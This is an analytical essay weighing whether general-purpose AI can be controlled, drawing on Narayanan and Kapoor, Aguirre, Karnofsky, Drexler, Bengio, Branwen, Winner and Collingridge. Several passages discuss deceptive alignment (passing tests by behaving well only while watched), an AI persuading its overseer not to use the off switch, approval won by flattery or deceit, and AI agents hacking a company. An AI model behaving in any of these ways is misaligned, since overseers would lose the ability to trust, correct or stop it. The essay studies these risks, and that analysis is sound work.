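Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because they say it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about where people will grant power to AI. Armed forces have no customers to lose, and they may fear a rival's head start more than an accident. The critic points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely and that the Pentagon asked the AI company Anthropic for access to its best model for "all lawful purposes".

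A system could also pass the early tests by behaving well only while people are testing it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to help catch deception. The critic doubts that this is an ordinary engineering problem and isn't sure it can be solved. If it proves hard to solve, the filter becomes much less reliable, because a system that deceives its testers would look most trustworthy just when people were deciding whether to trust it with more.

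### Between alignment and constant approval

Even a system trusted with an important job needs some control while it runs. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people tend to think of only two options, which are aligning the model, so that safety decisions are left to the AI while it runs, or having a person approve every action. They expect little from either. Attempts to train models to refuse harmful requests have proved brittle, and a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for help with a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords. Constant approval wastes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts to approve actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

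Those who think people can keep steering AI put their hopes in practical safeguards. Engineers can audit a system before use, monitor it, give it access only to what its task requires and make its actions reversible. They can add circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, have a second, simpler AI check its proposed actions, or design it to refer risky decisions to a person. Many of these methods come from computer security and from the engineering of complex systems such as power stations, where designers don't expect any one component to be trustworthy.

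This directly answers the fourth premise of the generality argument, that foresight has no adequate substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can surround a general-purpose agent with enough barriers that they don't need to predict what it will do. In the later guide, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Elsewhere they are sometimes less confident. They expect firms to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, because work slows down whenever a person has to specify or check something. They admit that giving in would make systems harder to understand and control, but they predict that the added risk will discourage firms from going too far. It probably will once firms notice the risk, but a firm that has removed most of its checkpoints has few places left where it would notice.

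They also predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. If so, control will depend on how well people do that work over many years, as well as on how well engineers design the barriers.

### Unforeseeable effects and resilience

Some readers took "normal" to mean predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the guide partly to correct them. Cars and social media changed society in ways that surprised people, because the effects came from how people and machines interacted and not from the machines alone. AI has already had surprising effects too. Few observers expected so many people to take up AI companions, or some people to develop delusions while talking to flattering chatbots. The widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor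 were writing. They also cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described the AI technology of the following years very accurately but mostly misjudged its social effects.

Their answer is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, organisations can patch their software faster, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences help whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI or an AI system acting on its own.

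Resilience is different from control, though. It limits the harm when people fail to direct, correct or stop a system, but it doesn't help them do any of those things. Someone could accept that generality makes AI harder to control and still want more resilience. Much of that resilience doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' efforts so far underwhelming, and say that many schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

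The amount of resilience needed depends on how bad the worst case could be. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later ruled that out. The critic thinks the danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices about how to use the technology, which no measurement taken now can determine.

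Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself in a continuing cycle. The guide mentions that cycle in a footnote, while its main text presents the framework as holding even if AI does improve itself. By July 2026 the condition had become more prominent. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, although he added that he was not very worried about self-improvement.

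### Two predictions about the limits of AI

The claim that people with AI tools can keep up with AI has testable consequences. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable chance, which limits how well anyone can do them, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

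Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't forecast meaningfully better than trained teams could turn out to be wrong. The critic, writing about a year later, cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs contests between people and AI models. Language models had already passed the median member of the public and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. If the trend continued in a straight line, they would match the best forecasters by the middle of 2027. On those figures, the prediction still holds in late 2026, and matching the best forecasters wouldn't refute it. But the gap was closing quickly, with no sign yet of the limit Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

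The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. The critic cites a controlled study from 2025 in which the language model GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in most one-to-one debates. However, people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to earlier tests, in which the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity. The critic also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These people were plainly not acting in their own interest, but individual cases can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a manipulative person would have been.

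Persuasion matters more for control than forecasting does, because a system that could reliably talk the person in charge of its off switch out of using it would defeat most of the other safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

Their broader claim, that AI will far outperform people in relatively few kinds of real-world thinking, has held up less well than either prediction. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for years, and slow reactions are not the main reason people fail at mathematics.

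### The claim that AI is not an agent

Philosophers have also defended the tool view by asking what kind of thing AI is. They dispute the historian Yuval Harari's claim, made on the television programme *The Daily Show*, that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Harari argued that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and so might take power away from people.

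Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this an increasingly common mistake. On Margaryan's account, an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which roughly means that it plans ahead, forms intentions, regulates its own conduct and can examine its own thinking. Margaryan says that machines can't currently do these things but doesn't argue this for each ability, and for some of them the claim is doubtful. An AI agent that compares printer paper suppliers and tries another when one's website is down shows something like forethought and self-reactiveness, at least from the outside.

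In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue that people can stand back from their own inclinations, ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and give reasons that others can challenge, partly because they live among other people in a shared world. A language model has no such life and produces likely continuations of text. Even people who expect human-level AI soon, they argue, picture a system that finds the means to a given goal without evaluating whether it should pursue that goal. Ober and Tasioulas therefore want people to treat AI as an "intelligent tool", used only after people have decided what is worth doing and which ways of doing it are acceptable.

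They say they are describing AI as it was in 2024 and as they expected it to develop soon. They also think nobody should try to build a machine with human-like reason, because using it as a tool would be wrong even if people had the power to. They cite as a warning Aristotle's defence of slavery, which treated some human beings as living instruments.

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, published in *Contemporary Aesthetics*, Holtgrave (2025) grants that "agent" can be defined loosely enough to include AI, but asks what the label would explain when a human agent is also involved. Suppose a painter buys a painting robot. Its pictures come out wrong at first, but with practice the painter learns which commands produce which results and comes to use the robot like a brush. The painter knows that the robot didn't make the picture, though a passer-by who lacks this practical knowledge thinks it did. Similarly,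 if someone burns their hair by trying to dry it with a toaster, saying that the toaster acted doesn't explain what happened.

Holtgrave expects the objection that nobody understands what goes on inside a neural network, and replies that photographers don't need to know the physics of a camera to get the picture they want. Another objection is that AI gives different outputs for the same input. Holtgrave replies that dice also give different results, but a person who throws them on purpose is still the only agent involved.

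This is persuasive as an account of responsibility. A firm that connected a badly tested system to its customers' accounts can conveniently excuse itself by blaming the AI. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) makes a related complaint about the public debate that followed an AI security incident at the company Hugging Face, arguing that talk of superintelligent beings escaping human oversight misdirects public concern.

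### Steering things that are not agents

But whether something is an agent is a separate question from whether people can steer it. Firefighters often can't control a forest fire, even though it has no intentions. A sheepdog does have intentions, and a shepherd can still direct it from across a valley. So even if all of these writers are right about agency, it doesn't follow that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system.

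Ober and Tasioulas concede that AI has autonomy in a minimal sense, because it runs without human guidance beyond a certain point and can produce outcomes "neither fully controlled nor predictable" by its designers and users. The generality argument depends on little more than this minimal autonomy, because a system can choose its own means without consciousness, virtue or the ability to question its goals.

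The inability to step back from a goal may even make AI harder to control. Ober and Tasioulas mention the paperclip thought experiment as an example of what goes wrong when a system can't do this. On a smaller scale, a human clerk in the office assistant's place might have wondered why the finance department hadn't paid the invoice. Managers rely on that kind of hesitation without thinking about it when they give orders to people. If AI systems lack it, someone else has to raise those doubts in time.

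Holtgrave's argument bears more directly on control, because it rests on practical knowledge. The painter controls the robot after learning what to expect from it, which is a form of foresight. Holtgrave and the defenders of the generality argument therefore agree that control requires foresight, but disagree about whether people can get it. A painter learns what to expect from one machine by using it repeatedly for one kind of work. But the manager of an AI office assistant may give it a different kind of job every day, and how it handled the calendar is a weak guide to how it will handle the payment account. Holtgrave says the article is about current narrow AI, although a footnote suggests that much of it would also apply to artificial general intelligence.

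Holtgrave also treats any gap between what the user wanted and what the system did as a sign that the user doesn't know the tool well enough. This view is hard to refute, because however strangely a system behaved, one could always say that its user hadn't yet learned to handle it. That explanation might be fair to a photographer with a new camera, but it's little help to someone whose agent is deleting their email.

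Generality also complicates the idea of AI as a tool. Holtgrave borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that a thing is a tool because of its place among other tools and tasks. A hammer is for driving nails, which join boards to make walls. But what a general-purpose system is for changes with each user, and sometimes with each request. The writer Antón Barba-Kay, whom Sacasas (2026) quotes in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, makes the same point as an objection to calling AI a tool, saying that the word implies a limited set of uses, whereas AI has as many uses as language does.

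### Tools that change their users

Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, also criticizes people who call AI "just a tool" for supposing that they can use it wisely and put it down unchanged. Sacasas thinks AI is more like an environment, which changes how people perceive and choose however carefully they use it. One reader at a company of 600,000 people reported that the teams using AI most carefully were the ones losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one, though Sacasas admits that this is an anecdote.

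Sacasas makes much the same objection to smartphones and social media, so it isn't specific to general-purpose AI. It also doesn't show that people can't switch a system off. Some defenders of the tool view share the worry. Margaryan warns against becoming too dependent on AI, and the Cosmos Institute's *Tool or Tyrant*, which is sympathetic to Ober and Tasioulas, identifies the gradual weakening of human autonomy as its main concern about AI.

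The worry about human judgement is a particular problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect control to depend more and more on people whose job is to specify what AI should do, watch it and step in when something looks wrong. Those people need enough independent judgement to recognise a bad result even when the system presents it well. If years of working with AI weaken that judgement, fewer people could know when to use the barriers and off switches, even if these all still work.

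## The case for building AI without the combination that makes it hard to control

If people can't be relied on to supervise general-purpose agents well for years, they could choose not to build agents that need so much supervision. People who take this third position accept much of the generality argument, but they think the danger comes from combining high levels of generality, autonomy and capability in one system.

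### Any two of the three

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks, or roughly capability. In March 2025 he thought only humans combined high levels of all three, and he wants it to stay that way for now. Developers could still build systems with any two:

| What the system has | What it lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
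| Autonomy and generality | High capability | A trustworthy personal assistant with limited abilities |
| Autonomy and capability | Generality | A self-driving car |
| Generality and capability | Autonomy | A passive expert system that gives answers and leaves the acting to people |

Aguirre would enforce this mainly through liability. A developer whose system had all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system did even if nobody could prove carelessness. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and wild animals. The developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that its controls were good enough. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. He would also legally cap computing to prevent superintelligence, starting at 10^27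 arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10^20 operations per second while it runs.

People would keep a great deal under this scheme, including scientific tools that are superhuman in one field. They would give up machines that could run a company or a research programme alone, at least for some decades or until the science improves. Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can always build AGI later and can't undo it once they have. People would keep control by staying at the centre of important decisions and requiring guarantees about whatever the system does alone. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs mathematically, and he hopes AI will help them prove, for example, that people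 can always shut down a much larger system.

These rules would allow the office assistant that paid the disputed invoice, because it was general and autonomous but no more capable than a clerk. So the proposal wouldn't prevent the failures that generality and autonomy cause by themselves, though it would limit how bad they could get. Aguirre acknowledges that systems with two of the properties still need "major efforts to manage", and that a tool can be dangerous in the way a chainsaw is.

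A more serious difficulty, which Aguirre raises in a footnote, is that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the other two, and a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training such systems to plan only a short way ahead or to avoid answering questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the passive expert, probably the most valuable system in the table, less useful.

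### Advice without execution

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI without autonomy. He criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, for assuming that any AGI would be an agent. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he describes two programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do.

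Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. He distinguishes this from an "oracle", a system with goals of its own that people confine to answering questions. A tool has no goals, so he sees no reason to expect it to trick its users. Users still get all of the analysis, but they have control because they must carry out the plan themselves.

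One objection is that a tool needs data, and collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replies that a tool can work with the data it has and recommend collecting more. Once some steps had proved reliable, people could stop reviewing them. This is sensible, but an organisation that kept removing reviews would gradually turn its tool into an agent.

Karnofsky guessed that planning and execution would be separate steps in the code of an advanced AI, so programmers could leave out the execution step. He was right about language models, which produce a request that other software then runs. But commenters on the repost objected at the time that another programmer could add the step back. Karnofsky thought that anyone reckless enough to release an AGI as an agent in a race for power would also ignore theories of safe agents, so the remedy was security measures to stop such people.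 He may well be right, but then the safety of tool AI depends on how well those measures stop others from turning it into an agent.

### General ability from many limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) instead proposes giving up the single system that does everything. General ability would come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources and time to complete it. One service might translate documents, another might design spacecraft, and others might develop new services when customers ask for them. Together, they could eventually do anything an AGI could, at a superhuman level, without an agent that has open-ended goals and rewrites itself. Drexler argues that such an agent would offer "no compelling value" anyway.

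A translator, for example, benefits from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, and a superhuman AI translator might know more of each than any person. Its job would still be finished once it had translated the text. An AI can therefore have broad knowledge without the broad range of action that makes a system hard to steer.

Drexler expects engineers to control AI systems through the way they develop and assemble the components, even if nobody understands the neural networks inside them. Engineers can restrict what information a component receives and what it retains between jobs. They can test it separately, release it as a fixed version and get independently built systems to criticise its proposals.

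Suppose the company replaced its office assistant with separate services for email, meetings and payments. The payment service could check every invoice against the finance department's list of disputes, whichever service had asked for the payment. That check would have prevented the mistake. But some component would still have to read the supplier's email and work out that moving a meeting now involved paying a bill. Dividing up the work makes many errors easier to catch, but whatever coordinates the services still has to do the open-ended part of the job.

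Drexler warns that linked services might behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects people to build AGI agents unless somebody prevents it, and concedes that advanced services would make this easier. His picture of AI as separate specialists has not held up very well, since a single general-purpose model now translates, writes code and plans. His separation of learning from use has held up better, because developers generally train a model first and then release a fixed version.

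### An AI that predicts and explains

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that removing the execution step isn't enough if training has already given the system goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore propose a "Scientist AI" whose training gives it no reason to pursue any. One part of the system generates theories that might explain the data, and the other answers questions with probabilities, giving more weight to theories that the data support better. Suppose the evidence makes one theory of a patient's illness 70% likely and another 30% likely. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first and a 20% chance under the second, the system should answer that the drug has a 69% chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2).

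Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, thinks both stages of training a language model can produce unwanted goals. A model that imitates human text may pick up human drives, and one rewarded for answers people approve of can win that approval by flattery or deceit. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did. It would treat "someone claimed that the drug works" and "the drug works" as different statements, and could learn from the first without accepting the second.

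Even an honest prediction can change events, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose sometimes asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a related principle, consequence invariance, under which training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's researchers argue mathematically that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. They reason that the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers to cause serious harm, and nothing in the training encourages this. How far the result applies to a real system depends on whether its developers can meet those conditions.

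Control here comes from the training objective. People would keep an AI that can explain, forecast and design experiments, and would give up having it act. However, one of the three main uses that Bengio and colleagues foresee puts action back. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause various harms.
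3. If the probability is above a limit that people have chosen, the system blocks the action.

This is a serious answer to the generality argument, because the guardrail could assess situations that nobody listed in advance. But it still needs a definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues themselves say that nobody seems able to define acceptable behaviour formally without listing every case. The agent being checked might have a motive to exploit a gap in the definition, even though a guardrail with no goals would not.

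Making the guardrail capable enough is another difficulty. Bengio says that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, and hoped to demonstrate the method well enough to persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training a guardrail at full scale. Until someone does, the best agents may be smarter than any guardrail of this kind.

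### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of restraint is unstable because agents earn more than tools and learn better.

The economic argument is that people mostly want results. A driver, for example, cares more about arriving than about getting excellent directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process. If a human accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the program improves, the human's share of the delay grows, and so does the profit from removing the human. Branwen adds that approval becomes less valuable, since users who trust a tool check its answers less, and a summary can omit the one important drawback.

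Branwen's less obvious argument is that a system will learn more from the same effort if it can choose which data to study, how long to spend on a problem and what to try next. Statisticians know this from experiments, where researchers who check results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the trials a fixed plan would require. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do whatever a tool does by not acting, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

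The proof is about performance and doesn't settle which system people should build. A circular saw without a guard can make every cut that a guarded saw can, but workshops still fit guards. Bengio and colleagues also partly answer the objection about learning by arguing that a system that only predicts can identify the most informative experiment and leave scientists to run it. That would preserve much of the benefit, but the scientists would still limit how fast the system learns.

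Tools also affect the world through the people who follow their advice. Branwen notes that so many drivers obey route planners that the planners change the traffic, and sometimes make it worse. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI tool looking for the most efficient plan has to consider every resource its owner has, including itself. If a manager asks how to handle supplier emails more cheaply, the AI might honestly recommend that the manager connect it to the email account.

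Drexler agrees that competition pushes people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI. But he thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategic ones, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate advice before taking it. Branwen concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to adopt them never to go away.

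### What developers chose

By late 2026, AI companies had largely done what Branwen predicted. In early 2025, Aguirre noticed that AI systems acted mostly as assistants, largely because they weren't yet competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. Once they became more competent, companies gave them more to do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says that developers make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. According to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading companies are still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to cut costs and make money quickly.

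The argument about learning also has some support. Developers began to reward models for sequences of actions that led to a checkable solution, such as working code. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. Other things also changed that year, so this kind of training can't explain the whole increase.

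Developers now delegate a large share of their own work to AI. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The company also said that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next. The 90% figure doesn't cover who chose what to build or who approved the code. If people still review that code, their review now makes up a much larger part of the remaining delay, and Branwen expects companies to start removing reviewers in that situation.

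All this counts against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default and Drexler's hope that broad agents would have little appeal. It is weaker evidence against Aguirre, who never expected companies to hold back voluntarily. He wants to make the combination so expensive that companies choose not to build it, and their behaviour doesn't show that they would build it regardless of the cost.

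A less drastic option would be to keep building agents but train them to rank human control above their other aims. The agents would keep all three of Aguirre's properties but would leave some tasks unfinished. Control would depend on whether the training worked and whether people had made their wishes clear. An office assistant trained this way might still pay the disputed invoice because nobody had told it not to.

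### The dispute over "just a tool"

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, transfer authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured letting AI make decisions where people's lives or safety are at stake. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to keep agency over the future.

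Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans like "AI should be just a tool" without changing what they build.

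Amodei has a point about the products. Autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense, which displays a plan and waits, couldn't have done that. His rivals can reply that they were talking about who decides society's future, and that a company can sell agents and still oppose letting them decide it. Amodei's complaint also applies to Anthropic, since he says all the companies are automating increasingly complex work.

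Those who favour handing over more decisions to AI have a good argument that if self-driving cars are shown to be safer than human drivers, more people will die if we insist on human drivers. But a self-driving car is autonomous and capable without being general, so Aguirre would allow it. Its safety record covers only driving. A system that made decisions about medicine, weapons and the distribution of money would need a separate record in each, because good results in one would be weak evidence of how it performs in the others.

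Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but people could hand over a great deal to AI one task at a time. Castro quotes Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. That could happen without anyone deciding to let AI govern. Amodei accepts that some tasks are different. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and he says "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but he hasn't said where those limits should be.

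## Whether earlier technologies were under their users' control

The second premise of the generality argument is that people could control earlier technologies because each did few things, in situations that designers could list. This is plausible for a toaster but less so for the car. A driver controls where a car goes, but cars have also filled cities with traffic that no driver wanted. People have also seldom agreed on limits for a powerful technology before it spread.

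### The instrumental view and its critics

The everyday view of technology is called instrumental because it treats every device as an instrument for somebody's purposes. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) divides this view into three beliefs: people know best what they have made, they firmly control it, and it is neutral, so any good or harm depends on how they use it.

Winner, a political theorist, finds these beliefs reasonable but doubts that they still hold for advanced technology. Most people can't repair the machines they depend on, and a specialist who understands one machine knows little about the rest. Large systems such as motorways and power networks seem to grow by their own momentum. Winner also thinks technologies aren't neutral, because they make some goals easier to pursue and others harder, whatever their users intend.

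The French thinker Jacques Ellul went much further in *La Technique* (1954), published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant all the rationally developed and absolutely efficient methods in every field of human activity. He argued that technique had become autonomous and now "obeys its own laws", which left no room for human autonomy.

*The New Atlantis* (2015) recounts two early replies to Ellul. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. The complaint is fair, because if technique covers almost everything people do efficiently, it's hard to say what controlling it would mean. Robert Watson-Watt, a radar pioneer, joked that Ellul had been "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper", while technologists like himself had grown up among wood shavings and brass filings. A radar builder's knowledge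 that people can adjust the sets and switch them off doesn't answer Ellul, who was writing about what happens to a whole society.

### The snowmobile

Winner illustrates the difference with Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to their region for fishing trips, and herders soon replaced their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles. The machines let them round up the reindeer in one fast operation, so they stopped staying close to the animals all winter. The tame reindeer then went wild, and only teams of snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families couldn't afford to buy and maintain the machines, so they sold their animals and gave up herding, and a society of near equals quickly became unequal.

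People can easily control a device without controlling its social effects. The snowmobiles did what the herders wanted, but the herders had very little control over how the machines affected their society.

Winner calls it "technological drift" when many separate choices about technology add up to a result that nobody chose. He thinks industrial societies half intend this, because they expect inventions to bring unplanned benefits and accept the harms in exchange. Some harms are surprising only because nobody tried to foresee them. Cities, for example, could have anticipated rising noise and limited it before it damaged people's health.

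Actions also had unforeseen effects long before modern machines. Winner quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun. Unforeseen effects on society therefore do not distinguish AI from the car, or even from a new law.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why drift is hard to stop even when people want to stop it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the central passage. The reasoning goes like this:

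1. When a technology is new, few people depend on it, so changing it is cheap.
2. At that stage, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects on society to justify restricting it.
3. The effects become clear as people buy the technology and arrange their work and institutions around it.
4. Those same purchases and arrangements make the technology expensive to change, so that by then "control has become costly and slow".

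More laboratory research can't fully solve this problem. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many of a technology's effects become evident only after people have turned it into products and used them on a large scale. The Sámi could easily have restricted snowmobiles in the first winter, but they had no reason to until the reindeer were wild and many families had sold their animals.

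Collingridge didn't conclude that control is impossible, and he advised people to keep alternatives available and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Such technologies tend to come in small units, take little time to build and need little capital or specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power has none of these advantages. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast rising demand and build extra power stations to be safe, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true.

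AI software does fairly well by some of these standards, because a developer can replace a faulty model much faster than an energy company can replace a reactor. But a firm that has replaced its clerks with an AI assistant can't quickly go back to human staff, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

### Five technologies compared

The difference between controlling a device and controlling its effects on society helps to sort the technologies that people most often compare with AI:

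| Technology | Control of the device | Control of its effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Car | The driver steers it and can stop it | Safety standards came late, and nobody planned how cars would reshape daily life |
| Aviation | Trained crews have good control | Good for crashes, after an early period of careless competition |
| Nuclear power | Usually good, with automatic systems for the fast parts | Public opposition slowed its growth in many countries, but existing plants are costly to replace |
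| General-purpose computer | It follows the program, including any mistakes in it | Poor, since few people considered the effects in advance |
| Social media feed | The company can change it, while users have only limited influence | Poor, and researchers still disagree about what the effects are |

People generally controlled the device well, but their control over its effects varied much more. Nuclear power is a partial exception to Collingridge's pessimism. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nuclear accidents do most of their harm locally, which provoked a public backlash widely thought to have badly held back the industry. So people can restrain even a large and expensive technology, though blocking new plants is a crude kind of control because it doesn't improve reactors.

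The general-purpose computer is the hardest case for the generality argument, because it shows that generality alone doesn't make a device uncontrollable. One machine can calculate wages, play chess and guide a spacecraft. According to Winner, the people who made computers more powerful seldom thought about the full range of uses, while those who worked on a particular use knew little about its social effects. Even so, the computer itself wasn't hard to control, because somebody had to write a program for each job, and the machine did only that job while the program ran. If it did the wrong thing, a programmer could usually find the faulty instruction and change it.

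### Why it matters who is to blame

Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media to explain why societies control some harms better than others. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and early aviation, once competed by neglecting safety, because other people suffered most of the harm. Regulation ended this competition by making the companies pay for the harm.

This requires someone to establish which company caused the harm. When a plane crashes, investigators can often trace the accident to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. But if a teenager becomes depressed after a year of watching recommended videos, the cause may be the videos, trouble at school, lack of sleep or a combination of things. Research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive, so regulators struggle to decide whom to penalise or what to change.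 Meanwhile, competition from TikTok has pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendations.

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people eventually learn what a technology does to society. Social media suggests that they may not, even after the technology has become very hard to change.

Transport has also had much longer to improve than AI has. In the first decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Cars look well controlled today partly because people have spent a century correcting them, and they might have looked much less so to an observer in 1920.

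Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Both kinds of use could occur in the same office. If an AI assistant pays a disputed invoice, the company can see the mistake on its bank statement and trace it to the assistant. But if the assistant's summaries gradually make the managers' decisions worse, there may be no single event to investigate.

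### When the device selects the action

A social media feed differs from a car in another way. A driver chooses each turn, but nobody at the company chooses the next video for each viewer. Software does that. Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, classifies technologies by how they stand between people and the world, and finds five stages so far:

| Stage | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object extends the body | Hammer |
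| 2 | A mechanism changes the size or direction of a force | Lever |
| 3 | The machine has its own source of power | Traditional car |
| 4 | The machine has built-in control logic | Industrial robot |
| 5 | The system uses a large neural network | Language model |

According to Vacura, people control every movement of a traditional car. An industrial robot works without constant supervision, but its behaviour is fully predictable because somebody has planned each of its movements. Systems based on large neural networks are partly autonomous, and nobody can fully predict or explain what they do. Vacura adds a hypothetical sixth stage for conscious machines, partly to show that a system can be unpredictable without being conscious.

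The line between the fourth and fifth stages is less clear than this suggests. Deep Blue followed explicit instructions, which should put it in the fourth stage, yet its programmers couldn't predict its moves. The fifth stage also includes some very limited systems, such as a neural network that reads postcodes on envelopes, which may be hard to explain but can only output a postcode. Vacura's classification therefore identifies machines whose behaviour people can't fully explain, but gives little information about how many different things those machines can do. Vacura even counts language models as a very advanced form of narrow AI because they specialise in text, a description that made more sense before developers turned them into agents.

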